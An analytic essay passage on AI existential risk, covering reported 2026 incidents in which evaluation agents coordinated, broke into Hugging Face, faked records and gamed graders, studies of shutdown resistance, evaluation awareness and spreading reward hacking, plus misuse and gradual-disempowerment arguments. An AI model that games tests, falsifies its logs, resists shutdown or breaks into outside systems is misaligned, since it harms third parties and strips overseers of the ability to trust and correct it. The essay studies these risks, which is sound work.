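The confined agent's customer gets bad software. The connected agent can hurt strangers, perhaps many of them, but its developers can end the runs and learn from what happened. They lose that ability only with the agent they cannot recall. That agent's objective is no worse than the others', and even its extra resources matter mainly because they help it defeat correction. A defect becomes a possible catastrophe when developers can no longer correct the agent. Whether the catastrophe is existential depends on how far the loss of control spreads and whether it lasts.

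The argument so far doesn't explain how a connected agent becomes one that people can't recall. An agent seeking only a good score on its current task has no reason to keep control after it is scored. To have a reason to seize the grader permanently, it would need a reward that keeps arriving, or a goal learned in training that extends past a single run. Long-running agents make this more plausible, but it is a further assumption, because defective tests alone don't give an agent such a reward or goal.

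A model might defeat attempts to correct it without openly resisting them. Developers increasingly use models to help with safety research, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, has examined whether models sabotage such work. It warns that a model that deliberately does this research badly, or just does it in an unintended way, could make future models less safe, and that this might be hard to detect.

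### The break-in at Hugging Face

There is now a real case of the connected agent in the table. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Three investigators, two of them from the evaluation organization METR, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data.

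Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of the tasks. They had read the paper describing the test and expected the grader to check how they had obtained their answers, though OpenAI had never switched that check on. So instead of simply submitting the answers, they looked for ways to fool the grader. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, mainly hoping to learn how the grader worked.

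This is strong evidence for the first two links. The agents pursued a score instead of the task, and they planned on a large scale. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached.

The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. The agents collected passwords, administrator rights and the use of other people's computers to pass a test, which is close to what Omohundro predicted about resources. They were less attached to their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs so that others could learn something, and "recruiters" pressured agents with little budget left. An agent that cares about a shared project can treat its own run as expendable, so a theory about each machine guarding its own off switch may have the wrong focus. Other experiments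 fit the theory better. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* describes tests in which several leading models resisted shutdown to complete tasks, with some disabling the shutdown program 89% of the time.

The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked results, all of them small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans; they were trying to deceive the grader. This is limited reassurance, because a method for faking a record works on both.

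The way the attack ended matters for the last two links. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs stopped at the same moment, including those of the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. METR quotes some that noticed they had lost access and decided to wait, and one that posted a notice telling the others. Correction worked, but most of the agents had stopped before Hugging Face locked them out, so it was a weak test of what they would have done under pressure. OpenAI has also said that agents went on compromising its own systems after 13 July, which was outside METR's remit.

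The investigation was limited in other ways too. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public material. The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Most of those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that Greenblatt says had itself produced roughly 5% of the activity. The most important limit for the causal chain is that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

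In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter argued that a more ordinary failure, the design of ExploitGym itself, was a significant cause. Its instructions told agents to hack and implied that a strict grader would fail them for using the wrong method. METR estimated that nobody could exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs as intended. This design explains well why the agents started cheating, but less well why they ended up in another company's computers. Developers also can't count on all their future tests being sound.

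### Other failures of the same kind

Cases similar to ExploitGym occurred in two AISI tests. In one, AISI accidentally gave a model a hacking task that was impossible to solve, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage. In the other, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

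*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to examine whether the model attacked because it thought it was playing a game. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar results in other companies' models. The model may therefore be making up an excuse for an action it was going to take anyway, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide for anyone monitoring it.

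The best evidence still suggests that such agents could not withstand human efforts to stop them. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarizes an earlier METR assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (copies running without permission) but could not have kept them running against a determined effort to shut them down. The models have improved since March, so this judgement may no longer hold.

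### Cheating that spreads

Developers usually correct a model by finding bad behaviour and rejecting it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this is enough when agents can see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which the agent could pass only by breaking a rule in its instructions. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

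Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped less than one would expect, because the rejected code still showed other agents a method that passed the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected.

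In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Even if each agent rarely cheats unprompted, a large group is likely to contain at least one that does. If each agent had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 256 would cheat is $1-0.99^{256}$, or about 92%.

Vaid's results also show that ordinary correction often worked. In one set-up, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks. The agents copied a shortcut and weren't trying to gain power or avoid shutdown,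 so the study supports the links about objectives and, more weakly, about correction, but has no bearing on permanence.

Correction before release relies on tests to show how a model will behave afterwards, but a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in the pre-release tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure isn't evidence of deception, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. How often the suspicion changes the model's behaviour is more telling. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked this suspicion to the model's behaviour in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, but gave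 little indication of which way the behaviour changed.

Tests make a model look safer than it is if it behaves better when it suspects a test, and more dangerous than it is if it behaves worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5 may have done. Developers can't correct for this unless they know which is happening.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strong for wrong objectives and wide-ranging plans, good for resource gathering, and patchier for continued operation. Agents have shown early signs of defeating correction by faking records, recognizing tests and, in a few cases, disabling shutdown programs. Nobody has seen an agent hold out for long against people trying to stop it, and there is no evidence of an outcome that people couldn't undo.

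### Whether most possible machines tell us about real ones

In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ben Garfinkel explained part of his doubt about *Superintelligence*. He argued that instrumental convergence is a claim about most possible goals, but engineers don't choose goals at random, so the claim is weak evidence about the machines they will build. Similarly, most possible arrangements of aeroplane parts can't fly, but that is no reason to doubt that an aeroplane built by engineers will fly. Garfinkel also doubted that developers would first make a machine highly intelligent and then try to give it good goals, because the same training shapes both. A cleaning robot, for example, can't do its job well until it has learned what its owners count as a clean house.

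The objection seriously weakens Critch and Krueger's comparison with a planet picked at random. They partly anticipated it, writing that the danger depends on the distribution from which the technology would come, which in turn depends on how much effort people put into safety. Opus 5.5's spotless record in Vaid's experiments also supports Garfinkel, if training explains it.

The reply is that training also selects, and it selects for whatever scores well. OpenAI didn't choose the ExploitGym agents at random, and it didn't want them to attack another company. The agents gathered passwords and computers anyway, because those helped them score well. The argument is stronger when it is about actual machines like these rather than possible ones. But the events of July 2026 are also compatible with Garfinkel's expectation that developers would see and fix problems along the way, since people saw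 this problem while the agents were still easy to stop.

### Whether machines need people

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and that AI does none of these. Because AI depends on people for power, chips and cables, they argue, a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep people alive. To do without them, it would need to fully automate mining, shipping, chip-making and construction, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.

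In this argument, each stage on the way to a loss of control is a "checkpoint", where people would see the danger coming and could act. Governments could refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction. Societies control how many data centres and power stations they build. If a machine tried to talk people into building these things for it, the remedy would be to train people and develop software against manipulation, as companies already do against fraudulent emails.

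AI's dependence on people is a strong argument against sudden extinction, but a much weaker one against a permanent takeover. Nothing that happened in 2026 undermines the argument against extinction, since the agents at OpenAI ran entirely on computers that people had built and were paying for. But Samuel Butler's machines also needed people, and he thought the machines would keep people for that reason, as people keep horses. A system that depends on human workers has a reason to keep them working, but no reason to leave them in charge.

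Richards and colleagues argue in the essay that intelligence doesn't decide which species survives, citing the Late Devonian, when spreading plants are thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped cause a mass extinction of many animals more intelligent than the plants. This example is a good reason to stop talking about superintelligence, but it also supports the other side, because it is very close to Critch and Krueger's argument that fast-copying machines could destroy people as a side effect without outthinking them.

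Checkpoints also give people a chance to stop, but they are unlikely to take it if every firm and government has a reason to continue. Data centres don't build themselves, as the essay puts it, but companies are building them as fast as they can.

### Whether anyone has to hand over the power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but over decades. They separate a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can affect. Organizations grant power slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and want a record of reliability first. A machine that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maker would fail at small jobs long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit a model's permissions, monitor it, and install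 the equivalent of circuit breakers, as engineers do with other machines, rather than rely on the model having good goals.

This is the most practical of the objections, and the break-in partly supports it. The agents could communicate and reach the internet because isolation failed, which is an old problem in computer security. Cancelling passwords eventually kept them out, and that didn't require a theory of machine goals.

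Two of the essay's assumptions look weaker after 2026. The first is that power is something organizations grant. Nobody gave those agents permission to enter Hugging Face. They found working passwords that someone had left exposed on the internet. The second is that good behaviour in small jobs reliably predicts good behaviour in large ones. A model that recognizes tests, and sometimes behaves differently when it suspects one, could build up a good record that is weaker evidence than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem for developers to work on. That may be right, but engineers haven't solved it, and AISI writes that "Alignment is not solved".

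### A difference of degree that can become one of kind

The coding agent has the same defect at all three levels, so a loss of control starts as an ordinary machine-learning failure. But the outcomes could still differ in kind, even though capability and access vary by degree.

Suppose $N_t$ unauthorized copies of an agent are running on day $t$. Each day the copies multiply by a factor of $1+g$, and then defenders delete a share $r$ of them:

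$$N_{t+1}=N_t\,(1+g)(1-r)$$

If the number of AI copies starts at 100 and grows by 10% a day, and defenders then delete 12% of them daily, about 4 are left after 100 days. If defenders delete 8% instead, there are about 330 and the number is still rising. This model is far too simple to predict anything, because real defenders would change tactics and real copies would need chips and electricity that people can cut off. But it does show how a gradual change in ability can produce an abrupt change in result.

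The 2026 incidents support Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that catastrophic risks are scaled-up ordinary harms, at least for wrong objectives and for agents that take more access than they should. That view no longer fits when correction fails, because people may then be unable to repair the system and try again. An ordinary harm and an existential one can therefore start from the same defect, and people working on that defect early can't tell from it alone which will follow.

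The boundary is also not sharp in practice. For several days in July, hundreds of agents were out of OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, but Hugging Face could still cut off their access.

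## Misuse and gradual harm: which other AI risks get the label

Some people who call AI an existential risk are thinking of misuse or gradual harm rather than a machine that escapes control. An AI system could do exactly what its user asks when the user wants to kill as many people as possible. Or many systems, each doing fairly minor harm, could weaken the institutions people depend on until they collapse or stop working for people. Neither danger requires every step in the loss-of-control argument, so the case for calling it existential has to rest on whether the harm would be severe enough to affect all of humanity and never end.

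### Biological attack

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. The usual example is a biological attack, because a contagious disease spreads from person to person, so a few attackers could harm far more people with it than with a bomb. An AI model might supply some of the expertise that an attacker lacks. The model doesn't need goals of its own, and a more obedient model would be more useful to the attacker.

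Recent evidence of risky requests is hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used its chatbot Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked these chats voluntarily and that there are no legal safeguards against such use. But research that "could have supported" a weapon includes a lot of legitimate medical work, so the five cases don't establish that anyone meant harm. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon.

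People also often cite an experiment in which researchers ran a drug-discovery program in reverse and got 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in six hours. The molecules existed only on a computer, though, and a poison doesn't spread from person to person. *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, describes the experiment and notes that heads of AI companies list biological weapons among the ways humanity might end, while many scientists think the present safeguards are good enough.

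Suppose an engineered disease killed 99% of the world's eight billion people. It would be by far the worst event in history, but 80 million people would survive. At 99.99%, 800,000 would survive. Either attack would be a global catastrophe on any definition, but existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes an attempt by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, to work out how AI might contribute to extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate damage to the climate. RAND concluded that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. It could still cause great devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers thought pandemics were a bigger extinction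 threat than nuclear war.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had escaped human control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a good answer for loss of control, but it doesn't address misuse. People who release a disease have no comparable way to hunt down the survivors, and may well die of it themselves.

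An attack could also raise the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the use of AI for weapons a possible "on-ramp" to other existential risks. For example, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity might frighten rival governments into giving AI systems military powers without proper testing.

The best defence depends on who the attacker is. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop someone acting alone, but it mostly won't stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter. Deterrence might work fairly well against the worst diseases, because a state that released one would endanger its own people. It won't work on someone who wants to kill everyone. Such people have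 usually lacked the means to do it, but the fear is that AI will give them those means.

It is also unclear whether to class an AI-assisted pandemic as a risk from AI or from engineered biology. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* names the two as separate threats. Such a pandemic belongs under both, so anyone who adds up estimates for the two may count it twice.

### The rogue human

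In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help is far more likely to do much earlier. Their essay, published on the website of the AI group fast.ai, responded to a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

The argument that AI may be dangerous in the wrong hands long before it is dangerous by itself is plausible for weapons. A system that can only give advice lacks money, a laboratory and the wish to kill, but a person can supply them. The argument is weaker when the danger is that a system could stop people from correcting it, since police can arrest a person. Accidents can also happen without misuse. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from a runaway superintelligence, but no rogue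 human had told them to attack that company.

Lazar and his co-authors care most about urgency. They write that if the statement's signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies among them should have shut down their data centres. They argue that if the danger was further off, harms already happening should come first. This doesn't quite follow, because some problems take so long to solve that people have to start early. But the essay also makes the practical point that a society that won't deal with the AI harms it already has gives little reason to be confident that it will deal with later ones.

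Lazar and colleagues also warn that the greatest risks from technology have come from people who used it to gain power and wealth, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were the people best placed to do so. They don't call this an existential risk, but an extreme version would be one. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. A ruler who could replace them all with AI systems might never lose power. That would be a stronger case of existential misuse than a biological attack, because permanent rule would be the whole aim. It also wouldn't require misaligned AI, since the systems would be following the ruler's orders.

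### Sorting harms by who is responsible

Critch and Russell wanted a classification that covered every large-scale harm from AI, including harms with no single culprit. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who trace a failure through a tree of questions. Their own tree has five questions about the people who created the technology. The examples below are fictional, except for the stock-market crash.

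| Question about the creators | Answer | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable? | No | Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many companies interact and crash the stock market |
| If so, did it expect a major effect on society? | No | Bigger than expected | Over half of people in their twenties use an advice chatbot, and whole groups of friends quit their jobs |
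| If so, did it expect a substantial risk? | No | Worse than expected | An email assistant gets better ratings by making its users nervous, and people grow to distrust each other |
| If so, did it intend harm? | No | Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that leads users to cause problems for one another |
| If so, was it acting for a state? | No | Criminal weaponization | Somebody adapts delivery drones to carry explosives |
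| | Yes | State weaponization | A government uses armed drones for mass killing |

The tree has a place for every case because each question has only two possible answers. Critch and Russell admit that this alone is of little use, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Their questions are more useful because the answers suggest who should act. An email assistant that goes wrong calls for better measures of whether it helps people, while a company that ignores known harm calls for outside audits.

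The tree doesn't separate existential harms from recoverable ones. In the 2010 crash, American shares lost over $1 trillion within minutes, and people then reversed the damage. A type that includes this crash could also include human extinction.

In the two weaponization branches, the AI doesn't have to be faulty, because its users chose the harmful purpose it serves. The first branch may not need a misaligned system either. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use a program that accurately predicts whether an applicant will be arrested, which is what they wanted it to do. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, some of them steal to get by, and the police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests confirm the predictions, and the next round of applicants does worse.

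A longer story, the "production web", extends this to all of humanity. Companies buy software that helps managers, then software that replaces them. Companies that keep human workers can't compete. Quality of life improves in almost every country at first, and many people who lose their jobs get generous payments. Meanwhile, automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they need nothing from companies outside the group. By the time people realize that these companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down easily, and even the best ending involves decades of hardship.

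This story still involves misalignment, even though no single machine has to seize power. The companies pursue profit, size and market share, which they learned to do by imitating human executives, and these goals come to conflict with human survival. The mismatch is between a whole economy and the people in it, so testing one model at a time could miss it.

The tree's questions are about what a system's creators intended, but somebody planning a biological attack would probably use a model that another organization had built. If its developers foresaw this misuse and didn't want it, the tree puts the attack under willful indifference, which is unfair to developers who tried hard to prevent it. Critch and Russell do include people who misuse somebody else's system in their discussion of criminal weaponization. The tree would be clearer if it had separate questions about creators and users.

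### Decisive and accumulative risk

Critch and Russell also call racism, misinformation and election interference "risk factors" for humanity's survival. Kasirzadeh (2024) develops a similar idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes two kinds of cause. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to withstand shocks, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

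Decisive and accumulative risks have equally bad end results but different causes. Decisive risk has a single source whose effects can spread almost everywhere at once, and each success makes the next easier. Accumulative risk has many sources, each affecting particular parts of society, and the damage from one makes the others worse. Kasirzadeh compares it to climate change, in which minor emissions add up to a significant total. Accumulative risk allows for partial recoveries, provided the overall trend is towards fragility.

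Her scenario, set in 2040, is called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms in it. Most of these harms are familiar, and the research she cites on them includes *Gender Shades* and the study that extracted personal data from GPT-2.

| Harm | The world in 2040 | Part in the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake recordings and personalized propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Deepens divisions and gets in the way of restoring order |
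| Insecurity | Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power and communication networks, small laboratories develop deadlier germs, and people can't tell which messages are real | Leads to the attack that sets off the collapse |
| Surveillance and lost trust | Democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves | Makes a joint response harder |
| Economic destabilization | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of wealth | Markets that were already unstable crash |
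| Rights infringement | Constant data collection feeds discriminatory profiling | Adds to the breakdown, though she doesn't explain how |

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets fail, and protests turn into riots. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of each other to cooperate. Minor faults in AI systems become serious in the confusion and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

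The scenario shows how manipulation and surveillance could turn a disaster that people might have survived into one they don't. But its trigger, a blackout across three continents, would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, whereas Kasirzadeh says that a "modest perturbation" could be enough once society is fragile. The deadlier germs play no part in the ending. The scenario would be better evidence for her hypothesis if a smaller shock set it off.

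### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route, but one that needs no final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests reasonably well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving them partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work and thought. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. AI may also respond more efficiently to incentives that were already bad for people. Problems in one area then spread to the others, for instance when companies use their wealth to influence laws. Eventually, people can no longer affect what happens to them.

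A government that depends on workers' taxes and human soldiers' loyalty has a reason to keep both groups reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from automated companies and most of its security from machines, it would have less reason to do so. This could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may be richer than before. If the disempowerment is absolute, they may be unable to get even what they need to live. Nearly everybody would call permanent absolute disempowerment an existential catastrophe. The relative form is a borderline case, as is the future Samuel Butler imagined, in which people live comfortably but rank below machines.

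The two accounts are easy to confuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as ending in a critical event, as Kasirzadeh does, but its diagram shows a version of the disempowerment story, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive. Society breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in the disempowerment argument it may run very efficiently without needing people. Emergency power supplies would therefore help with the first problem but not the second.

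### Whether the harms compound

The accumulative view needs evidence that AI harms build on one another faster than people can repair them. Let $D_t$ be the damage to a society's institutions in year $t$. Each year brings new damage $h$, existing damage causes more in proportion $g$, and people repair a share $r$:

$$D_{t+1}=(1+g-r)\,D_t+h$$

With $h=1$, $r=20\%$ and $g=10\%$, the damage levels off at $h/(r-g)=10$, however long the harms continue. If $g$ is 25% instead, the damage passes 10 after nine years and 200 after fifty. A long list of biased, leaky or manipulative systems is evidence about $h$, but the argument depends on whether $g$ exceeds $r$, and nobody has measured either rate for a whole society.

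Kasirzadeh acknowledges much of this, and says researchers need ways to recognize when disruptions become critical, trace how they interact, and quantify the combined risk. She answers the objection that her model is too complicated to be useful by saying that the world is complicated, and that this is a reason to monitor it and run simulations. This is a fair defence of the research, and some loops, such as the one between surveillance and public resistance, are plausible enough to study now. But it doesn't justify her conclusion that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, because two hypotheses that both lack good estimates aren't necessarily equally likely.

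Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. The people in them notice little and hardly fight back, whereas English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike over AI in 2023. In the equation, $r$ should rise as the damage becomes obvious. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly, because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

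His own evidence is mixed, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Resistance could even cause the shock, and Jedlička thinks the worst disruptions may come from people's expectations about AI as much as from AI itself. Competition is also an objection to his point about different countries. If a country that keeps people in charge falls behind economically or militarily, as the slower companies did in the production web, it may not be able to keep them in charge.

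### Whether a collapse would last

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that past civilizations were far less connected, and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of how quickly a local crisis can now spread. Connection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why humanity would fail to recover, which is the other half of the severity test. Countries recovered from the pandemic even though it reached nearly all of them.

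A better reply is that earlier societies usually had surviving neighbours who could preserve knowledge or resettle the land, whereas a global collapse would leave none. Recovery would be slower and less certain, though survivors would still have books, tools and scrap metal. The disempowerment argument makes a stronger case for permanence, because people who wanted to reverse the change would already have lost the wages, votes and ability to strike that they would need. However, it is difficult to show that people would ever lose that much power.

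### How far the label can stretch

Kasirzadeh hopes to bring together people who work on social harms and those who work on extinction. She proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear treaties, and a network of bodies that monitor accumulating damage in particular sectors and share their findings. This seems sensible whether or not the damage could be existential. She also allows for a weaker version of her view, in which the accumulated risk is catastrophic but not existential.

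The stronger version could make the label almost useless. Corruption, bad schools and high inflation also weaken a society's ability to withstand a shock, and if that is enough, nearly every serious problem is an existential risk. Kasirzadeh says that only "critically significant" social risks qualify, but she leaves the threshold for later work. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) avoids the difficulty by arguing that harms which build up through everyday use of AI deserve sustained attention just as existential risks do, which doesn't require showing that they could end civilization.

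Critch and Russell's phrase "risk factor" allows a middle course. A harm is a risk factor if removing it would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and its importance depends on how much less likely:

$$\Delta=P(\text{catastrophe})-P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{harm removed})$$

Manipulation could then matter a great deal to existential safety without being an existential risk itself, while a harm with a tiny $\Delta$ would get no special priority on this ground. However, the measure can't divide a risk among its causes. If a collapse has a 1% chance of happening and needs both a manipulated public and an insecure power grid, removing either would prevent it, so each has a $\Delta$ of the full 1%.

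## How extinction warnings reached the public and governments, 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, the argument about existential risk from AI took place mostly among researchers, philosophers and their donors. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let anyone try a capable language model, and in March 2023 it released a stronger model, GPT-4. By November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries had signed a declaration about catastrophic harm from AI.

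### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the mild open letter of 2015, published a much blunter one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), soon after GPT-4 came out. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed. They included Elon Musk, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and several people who had helped shape the category, such as Stephen Omohundro, Andrew Critch and Huw Price. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel in 2009, signed too. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it wasn't asking for a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market.

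The letter did not separate existential risks from ordinary harms. One paragraph asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, whether they should automate every job, and whether they should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter called for watermarks, audits and legal liability, all of which would help with existing problems. Its first footnote cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models.

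All four objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the danger from powerful digital minds was hypothetical, whereas companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected to describing machines as agents, because it draws attention away from the people who build them, who they said should be held accountable.

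Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter asked about propaganda and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But it didn't mention discrimination or the treatment of workers, which the AI ethics community had spent years documenting. Their point about builders is right, and it doesn't conflict with the causal test. Even when an agent does something that nobody intended, the company is still responsible for having trained it and given it internet access.

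### Hinton and Gebru

News broke on 1 May 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google after a decade so that he could speak openly. Jennifer Korn reported that he told CNN he wanted to "blow the whistle" and make people worry about how to stop machines from getting control. At a conference two days later, he argued that machines that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would know how to manipulate people and could then get people to act for them (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). Critch and Krueger had listed this persuasion route in 2020, and it partly answers the argument that AI is safe because it depends on human workers.

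CNN's interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton about Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper, according to Fast Company. Hinton replied that she and her colleagues had "rather different concerns from mine", and that these weren't as "existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. West Hawaii Today (2023) printed his answer in a column that doubted he was a whistle-blower, since he had revealed nothing about what Google was doing.

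Hinton was right about severity, because a permanent takeover would be worse than anything Gebru had studied. But he was comparing a possible event with existing harms, without considering how likely the takeover was or whether anyone could do much about it yet. Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales of certainty and extremity would have helped him make the comparison.

Mitchell, whom Google had also forced out, was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken up while he held a powerful position there. She called it a privilege to jump past discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to "something farther off". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, told Fast Company that women, particularly women of colour, had raised the earliest and most concrete concerns about AI, and that people seemed to find them easy to ignore. The critics had a point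 about whom the public listens to, though their objections don't bear on whether machines could take over. Hinton's resignation made headlines around the world with a worry he had only recently come to take seriously.

Bengio, who had shared computing's top prize with Hinton, told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. But his main concern at the time was misuse, specifically that people would use chatbots to destabilize democracies. So the best-known scientists who gave warnings that spring weren't all warning about the same thing.

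### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, found a sentence that all the signatories could accept. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* of 30 May 2023, the center wrote that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". David Krueger, Critch's co-author, had suggested using a single sentence.

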